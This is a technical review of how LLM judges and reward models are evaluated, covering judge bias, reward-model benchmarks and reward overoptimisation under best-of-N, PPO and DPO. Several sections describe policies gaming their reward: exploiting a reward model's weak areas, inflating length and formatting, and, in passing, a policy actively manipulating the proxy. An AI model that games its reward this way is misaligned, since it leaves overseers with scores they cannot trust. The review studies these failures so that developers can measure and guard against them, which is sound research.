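The weak point is the definition of equal quality, which relies on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini that correlated at only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. If a model's answers have a real strength that GPT-5 and Gemini miss, the model would appear to show self-preference when it chose them for that strength.

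Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. All ten then scored all 300 selections on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher. But other judges also gave high scores to selections from strong models.

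The team therefore fitted a regression that accounted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. With all ten judges, the remaining self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.06, after the team excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The selections contained none of the models' own prose, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for a familiar writing style.

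Labels had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Judges gave scores about 0.4 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true. Evaluators should therefore hide the source of an answer, which is easy to do.

### Correcting a win rate for judge error

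The earlier calculation for human raters assumed that they were equally accurate whichever answer was better. A biased judge is not. Let a be the chance that it picks the trained model's answer when that answer is better, b the chance that it picks the baseline's answer when that one is better, and t the true win rate. The observed win rate is

w = t·a + (1 − t)(1 − b),

and solving for t gives

t = (w + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

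Suppose the judge reports a 60% win rate for the trained model.

| Judge right when the trained model is better | Judge right when the baseline is better | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 83% |

The two accuracies average 80% in every row, so an evaluator can't tell from a single accuracy figure which case applies. The judge's errors make a real improvement look smaller in the first row, but there was no improvement in the second.

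Bias is worse than noise because more data doesn't remove it. With the judge from the second row and no real difference between the models, 500 comparisons would typically give a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. With 50,000 comparisons, the interval would narrow to about 59.6% to 60.4%, which still excludes the true win rate of 50%. This judge would put the trained model ahead whenever its true win rate was above 33%. If the error rates were equal in both directions, the better model would still come out ahead on average, so a large enough sample would show which model is better.

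*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a similar limit in searches for the best items in a set. When the analysis ignored the judge's bias, choosing the comparisons more efficiently raised the share of the best items found only from 50% to 51%. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) reports that uncorrected estimates can stay biased even when the labels score well on standard accuracy measures. Yet most evaluators treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). That paper's method builds both of the judge's error rates into the estimate.

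Estimating those rates requires hand-labeled pairs, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of 100 pairs that people labeled as better for the trained model, and on 70% of 100 pairs they labeled as better for the baseline. If the corrected win rate over 500 judged comparisons is 50%, its margin of error is about 11 points either way. If the 200 labeled pairs were a random sample of the prompts, the human labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points. The correction's margin is wider because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the win rate directly.

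### How much labelling a judge can save

A better method combines the judge's scores with human labels. The evaluator has the judge score a very large set of answers, then uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how far the judge's average is off. If the judge's scores correlate with the human labels at ρ, the best weighting reduces the number of labels needed by up to a fraction ρ², or up to a quarter for a correlation of 0.5.

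Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its judgments can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 90 of the 100 answers. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, and an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 560. If the judge were right about 98 of the 100 answers, that number could fall to about 185. If the judge is only as accurate as the model, the share of labels saved approaches one half as their accuracy approaches 100%.

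A strong judge can save a lot of work when evaluating weaker models. The savings are more limited for the newest models, because there may be no judge more accurate than they are. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were even smaller than the theoretical maximum.

### When judge and reward model share a lineage

A judge's error rates on one set of answers may not hold for another, and preference training can change them. Suppose a judge tested on answers from older models is right 80% of the time, whichever model wrote the better answer. A team then trains a policy with a reward model that, like the judge, gives extra credit for headings and lists. The trained policy's answers have more headings than the baseline's, so the judge picks them more often, both when they are better and when they are worse. Its accuracy might rise to 90% when the policy's answer is better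 and fall to 70% when the baseline's is. The team would then report a 60% win rate for a policy that gave the better answer only half the time.

Judges and reward models share such biases. Zhou and colleagues had a language model add an irrelevant feature to the worse answer in each pair, then tested 11 judges and 7 reward models on the altered pairs. Attractive formatting reversed 12% to 62% of the judges' correct verdicts and 20% to 50% of the reward models'. Added length reversed 11% to 74% for judges and 13% to 38% for reward models. Accuracy on unaltered pairs predicted these reversals poorly. Two reward models were each right on about 83% of the unaltered pairs, but the added features reversed 11% of correct choices for one and 23% for the other.

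Evaluation and training are even more closely connected when a judge supplies the training data. *Agent-as-a-Judge* notes that developers now use judges' verdicts for reward modelling and for filtering synthetic training data, as well as for comparing finished models. If one judge labels the preference pairs and later scores the trained policy, a higher win rate mainly indicates that the policy has learned what this judge picks. Using two versions of the same model for these roles, or two models trained on the same preference data, makes the overlap less obvious but doesn't remove it.

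Validating a judge can also be circular. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly compare a model with another model's labels. All the agents and judges also came from one model family.

Evaluators can use a judge from a different developer or combine several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tested a panel of different models by comparing its rankings with Chatbot Arena's. A panel reduces errors that only one member makes, but four of Soumik's five judges, from three developers, strongly favoured Markdown, so a majority vote among the five would too. Evaluators could detect the shift in error rates by collecting new human verdicts on the trained policy's answers. By Dorner's limit, when the judge is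 no more accurate than the policy, they would need at least half as many human verdicts as they would without a judge.

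## Benchmarks for reward models, and whether they predict training results

Unlike a judge, which scores a finished policy, a reward model shapes the policy during training, so a developer who picks a poor one may find out only after paying for the training run. Researchers have built benchmarks to test reward models before training. The evaluator gives the reward model a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better, and checks whether the better answer gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which it does, and random guessing would get 50%.

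### Preference labels and correctness labels

The labels can record what people preferred or which answer is correct. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used both kinds to build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The preference labels are 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena who compared answers from 20 leading models. For the correctness labels, a language model answered 2,555 questions 32 times each, and a program checked the answers. The questions came from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following.

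Preference labels can cover any request, including a poem or personal advice, but voters disagree, which limits how accurate any scorer can be. The best reward model in PPE, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes (excluding ties), and a panel of language-model judges matched 68.6%. Correctness labels don't have this limit, but Athene-RM-70B still picked the correct answer in only 69% of pairs on average, and in 59% on a set of very hard science questions. Correctness labels also cover only what a program can check, and Frick and colleagues had to assume that well-informed people would always prefer the correct answer.

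RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, sorted into chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the prompts and answers come from tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. RM-Bench, also from 2024, took its prompts from RewardBench but varied the style and length of the answers, to test whether a reward model still recognises the right answer when a wrong one is longer or better formatted.

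### Inside RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. They took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations that users had agreed to share, because reusing prompts from the tests that developers later run on their finished models can inflate the agreement between the benchmark's scores and those test results. They also checked for overlap with twenty common tests.

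| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
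| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and gets credit only if the right answer scores highest. Random guessing scores 25%, and the test is harder than comparing a single pair. A reward model that ranks 90% of the right-wrong pairs correctly can score anywhere from 70%, if each error falls on a different prompt, to 90%, if it gets all three pairs wrong on every prompt where it makes an error.

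The team needed wrong answers that a reward model couldn't identify from some irrelevant feature. For precise instructions, a program checked whether answers met the constraint, and all four answers to a prompt came from the same language model so that they would be similar in other ways. For factuality, the team prompted models to insert subtle errors into some answers and left others unchanged. Reward models detected the planted errors more easily than natural ones. The team then kept only the items for which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was accurate, which removed about 30% of them. This check would not catch an error that both models missed, so the factuality labels depend partly on the two models' judgment.

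The Ties domain tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, red and violet are both correct, and training has no reason to favour one over the other. The Ties score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest incorrect one must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. If a reward model gives red 3.0, violet 2.7 and brown 1.0, both conditions hold, because violet is 1.7 above brown and only 0.3 below red. Scores of 5.0, 2.7 and 2.5 keep the same order but fail the second condition, and training on them would push the policy towards red much harder than away from brown.

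The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. In the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork came first with 84.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). Precise instruction following was the hardest domain, and the Skywork model's 66.3 was the best score on it among the leading models. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report figures above 90% for newer models, including 93.4% for GPT-5 without extended reasoning. But they split each set of four answers into three pairs and left out Ties, so their figures are not comparable with the 84.1.

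### Choosing answers and training policies

To test what a reward model's benchmark score predicts, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven common tests. The tests covered mathematics, programming, factual recall and general instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the answers they selected.

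That relationship is strong, but the conditions favoured finding one. The team had also tried better models for writing the answers, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered much less, and results were no longer consistent across tests. A developer with a strong policy should therefore expect the benchmark to be less useful than 0.87 suggests.

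The team used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before this training. A version the institute had trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the Tulu family, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
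| 3 from the Tulu family, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the Tulu family, trained only on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. In the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and PPO results by about one. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking answers, but PPO training with it improved the policy by just 0.4 points.

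Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about +0.72, most of it due to the reward model that scored 6.1. Without the three reward models trained on reversed labels, it is −0.72. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results is +0.66. The negative correlation reflects the mixture of reward models that the team chose to test, so it doesn't mean that a higher score generally leads to worse PPO results. But a developer who picked a reward model from the top of this list would have made a poor choice for PPO.

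Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, either in the model each was built on or in the prompts used to train them. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are closely related, since both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The Llama-based reward models could also rank the Tulu model's answers well, as they did in the best-of-16 test, so the harm must come from something that matters in PPO but not in selection. The team found the same pattern with RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench, so it isn't specific to their own benchmark.

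The PPO results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which could hide a later collapse in the policy. The nine tests mostly measure skills with checkable answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about which policy people would prefer.

### Human votes on the trained policies

Frick and colleagues used human judgments to measure training results. They chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench and assembled 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers used each reward model's scores to build a separate dataset of preference pairs, then trained one policy on each dataset with DPO. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank. The randomly drawn ranks were the same for all nine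 reward models, so the datasets differed only because the models scored the answers differently.

The nine policies and three unaltered Llama models ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors compared pairs of anonymous answers and cast 12,190 votes. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored highest of the nine, with 1216 points against 1178 for the model it started from. A 38-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below their starting point, though within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model came last of the nine, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family.

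The team then checked which measurements would have predicted this order. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with it. Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted it best. The team also had each reward model rank the 20 models in the vote data, but how closely that ranking matched the voters' barely predicted the order. DPO learns from single pairs, where errors don't average out as they do in a ranking. Among the correctness tests, mathematics predicted the votes best.

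Prediction also improved when the team judged each reward model by its weakest category of prompts instead of its average, with correlations of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training will exploit whatever area the reward model judges badly. That fits the result, although DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy has fewer chances to find such weaknesses than it does with PPO.

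Frick's team reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the votes. With only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also tried 12 metrics in 12 domains, and the best of many predictors usually looks better than it would on new data. The accuracy test and the final vote both relied on visitors to the same site, which should raise the agreement between them. When the team adjusted the votes for the style of the answers, the preference metrics predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness metrics did as well as before. The two highest-ranked reward models, both named Athene, came from a project that shared several members with Frick's team. This can't have swayed the votes, because visitors did not know which model had written which answer, but a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

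### Right choices for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (human preferences) | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% |
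| Correct choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, PPE | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are almost equally accurate as reward models. Researchers used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy by reinforcement learning, and reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, programming and general conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

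The lower half of the table gives Lai and colleagues' explanation. In their example, someone writes that their presentation went terribly, and the reward model compares a kind answer with a clinical one. It correctly picks the kind answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer's bulleted list makes it easier to scan. The choice counts as a success when measuring accuracy, but a policy trained on many such choices could learn to write lists.

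To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and judge whether the reward model's explanation captured the same decisive point. They counted a correct choice as fully correct only if the explanation also matched. This stricter score correlated with the results of the policies they trained at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

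Only about seven policies seem to have been tested, and one of them had collapsed, so the exact figures are not very reliable. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9. The reward models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between about 73% and 76%, which is too little variation to predict much. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and did the marking, also had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any model tested, as low as 1.6%.

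A written explanation also may not give the real cause of a choice. False date labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts, but its explanations never mentioned them. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence by changing how reward models are trained. They trained one set on correct choices alone and another to give correct choices with matching explanations. Policies averaged 53.9 before training, 59.4 after training with 14-billion-parameter reward models of the first kind, and 61.7 with those of the second. The gain is modest, and part of it comes from tests that language models judge.

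### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an accurate reward model can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO sample answers from the policy, then raise or lower each answer's probability according to how far its score is above or below the average. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with probability 25%, and two reward models score them on a scale from −1 to 1.

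| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| Third | −0.3 | 0.79 |
| Fourth | −0.9 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0 | 0.80 |
| Variance | 0.45 | 0.0005 |

Both models put the four answers in the correct order, so they get all six pairs right and have the same accuracy. Most of Model B's score range separates sensible answers from gibberish, which this policy never writes.

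In a simplified policy with one adjustable number (a logit) per answer, the gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times its score minus the average score, or p × (score − average). For the first answer, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 with model A and 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with model B. After one step of size 1, the first answer's probability rises from 25% to 31% with model A and to 25.2% with model B.

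The KL penalty would prevent more training from fully closing the gap. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy gives the first answer more than 99% of the time under model A but only 33% under model B. In best-of-4 sampling, both reward models always select the first answer, so they produce the same result.

Multiplying model B's scores by 30 would give these four answers the same spread as model A's, so variance is comparable only between reward models that share a scale. Razin and colleagues therefore normalised all rewards before comparing them. Rescaling is also an imprecise fix, because the same multiplier applies to every prompt, including those where model B already separates the policy's answers well.

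Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a set amount. This minimum grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance across training prompts, so cutting that variance to a thousandth raises the minimum tenfold. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate model gives a high score to a good answer. Unlike the first proof, this one uses the simplified kind of policy in the example. Both proofs assume exact gradients, but real training only estimates them.

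To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward, which stood in for human preference. Five of the reward models had learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The team made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores while keeping their order, so it was perfectly accurate.

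| Reward model trained on | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None (compressed gold reward) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, but with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner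 and could fall. The negative correlation is due in large part to the compressed model, which no developer would build on purpose. But something similar can happen by accident. In Wu's experiments, label errors shrank the gaps between scores well before they did much harm to accuracy.

The table also shows why answers from other models make a poor test. The reward model in the third row is 13 points more accurate than the one in the first row on the dataset's answers, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's own answers. A public benchmark has to use answers from a fixed collection of models, so it measures something closer to the last column.

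Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several small Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. If the Llama-based reward models in Malik's experiment gave the Tulu model's answers similar scores, that might explain why they could choose well among its answers but not train it well. Neither team tested this explanation.

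### Designing a better test

Some of the weakness comes from how benchmarks choose their pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark designs by how well their scores tracked overoptimisation. The researchers recommend making right and wrong answers as alike as possible apart from correctness, comparing many of each, and taking answers from a variety of models. If every right answer in a mathematics set is a long worked solution and every wrong one is a bare number, a reward model can score 100% just by rating longer answers higher.

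RewardMATH, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, compares one correct solution with several incorrect ones. According to its project page, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, scores on it correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while those on the first RewardBench did so only weakly. RewardBench 2 follows much of this advice, but its PPO results still levelled off, so better pairs alone don't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also found that a design tuned to track overoptimisation extremely closely became a worse predictor of performance on some tasks, and they advise against making such tracking the sole aim.

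*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance. It also found that, for a fixed total number of answers, collecting more answers per prompt improves a benchmark more than adding prompts. One reason may be that this gives more pairs to compare. Two answers for each of 500 prompts make 500 pairs, while five for each of 200 prompts make 2,000 pairs from the same 1,000 answers.

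Newer benchmarks are increasingly checked against outputs from models trained with the reward models, or against outputs the reward models select. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correlation with the resulting policy among the criteria for a good benchmark. The check often covers only selection. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares its rankings of 20 reward models with their best-of-16 results, which, on Malik's evidence, may be a poor guide to PPO results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, includes PPO runs. Its rank correlation with them was 0.37, higher than for the benchmarks it was compared with.

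### What accuracy is needed for

A reward model's accuracy determines whether a higher reward means a better answer. Of the four public reward models in Razin's experiment, RM-Gemma-2B spread its scores most widely for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, and the rise did not carry over to the gold reward. Malik's policies did worst with a reward model trained on reversed labels, ending up to 16 points below where they started. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the reference policy. A very low benchmark score is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model.

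Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling. Real reward models make errors, and accuracy averaged over pairs doesn't show where in the ranking they occur. Suppose a reward model puts 15 of 16 answers in the right order but scores the worst answer highest. It orders 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, but selects the worst answer every time. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies this problem by comparing a reward model's ranking of answers in a fixed pool with their true quality.

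For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own policy's base model and prompts, instead of downloading the model itself. Developers can also run the test on their own policy by sampling several answers to each training prompt, having people or a program label some of them, and measuring the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its normalised scores. The result may not hold later in training, because the policy's answers change.

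## What happens as a reward model is optimised harder: experiments and theory

A reward model that once ranked a policy's answers correctly may stop doing so as those answers change. This fits Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is qualitative, but developers need to know how far they can optimise before more reward stops helping.

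### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring this with people is expensive, because detecting small differences takes many comparisons at every stage of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one using either best-of-N or PPO. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track the proxy reward (the small model's score) and the gold reward together.

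The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and eventually fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Both constants are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. α measures the initial gain in gold reward per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N.

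| d | KL divergence (nats) | N required, approximately | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is gone at d = 5. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion sampled answers per prompt, which nobody will do, so with these constants best-of-N would waste a lot of computing long before it did serious harm. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve beyond that point is extrapolated.

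Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The decline is more gradual under the second formula. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

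The gold reward rose and fell over a far larger KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-N, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold reward peaked higher.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. As their size increased, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the team could predict the peak gold reward for different sizes. More data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass.

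A larger policy was no more prone to overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

The KL penalty was no better a safeguard than stopping training early, because a policy trained with it had the same gold reward as an unpenalised policy at the same KL divergence. The penalised policy had a higher proxy reward at that divergence, so the gap between its two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

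### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, where the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.5. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for positive noise. An answer that scores 3 above average on the proxy is on average 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2 above average in gold reward. This shortfall, called regressional Goodhart, means the proxy overestimates the gold reward of the selected answers, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

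Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that held in the training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep raising scores for length even after answers have become far too long. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more specific case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

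The taxonomy that Gao's team used, which Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018, has two other kinds of Goodhart effect. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

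### The gold model is not a person

The main limit of this design is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention raters who choose answers that only appear to do what the raters intended. In experiments by Wen's team, training raised people's approval of wrong answers. Under a gold model trained on such approval, this change would appear as an improvement.

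Replacing human raters with a gold model also makes the proxy's task easier, because the gold model's labels are always consistent, while raters disagree on about a quarter of pairs. In Gao's experiment the gold and proxy models were both built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. As the policy drifts, its outputs also move away from the gold model's training data, so the gold score is least reliable at the far end of the curve. Human ratings might start to fall earlier or later than the gold score does.

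Some evidence from human judgements suggests that the fall is real, so the existence of a peak is much better established than its position. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, count the summarisation study by Stiennon's team among several earlier reports of overoptimisation, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### The same pattern without a reward model

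Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint. They also tested two related methods, IPO, which uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. In place of gold reward, they used the models' win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

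For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the constraint was loose, the policy often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. GPT-4, the judge, has its own biases, so these curves have the same limit as the gold-reward curves.

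The problem arises because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of answers that appear in the data. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give answers A and B, and the data contain one label preferring A and one preferring B. The loss is then lowest when A and B remain equally likely. A policy that gives each answer half the time meets this condition, but so does one that gives each 1% of the time and spends the other 98% on answer C, which no rater has seen. In a small artificial environment, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted probability to sequences absent from the training data.

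Adding a length penalty changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline, so the policies were exploiting more than summary length.

### How much of the gain is length

In ordinary RLHF, longer outputs can account for nearly all of the increase in reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and machine-generated pairs of dialogue replies (RLCD).

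One study separated the effect of length on reward from other effects by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose 100-token answers score 1 and 200-token answers score 2, both before and after training. If the policy moves from 100-token answers to 200-token answers, its reward rises by one point, but the gain within each group is zero.

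| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO rewarding length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

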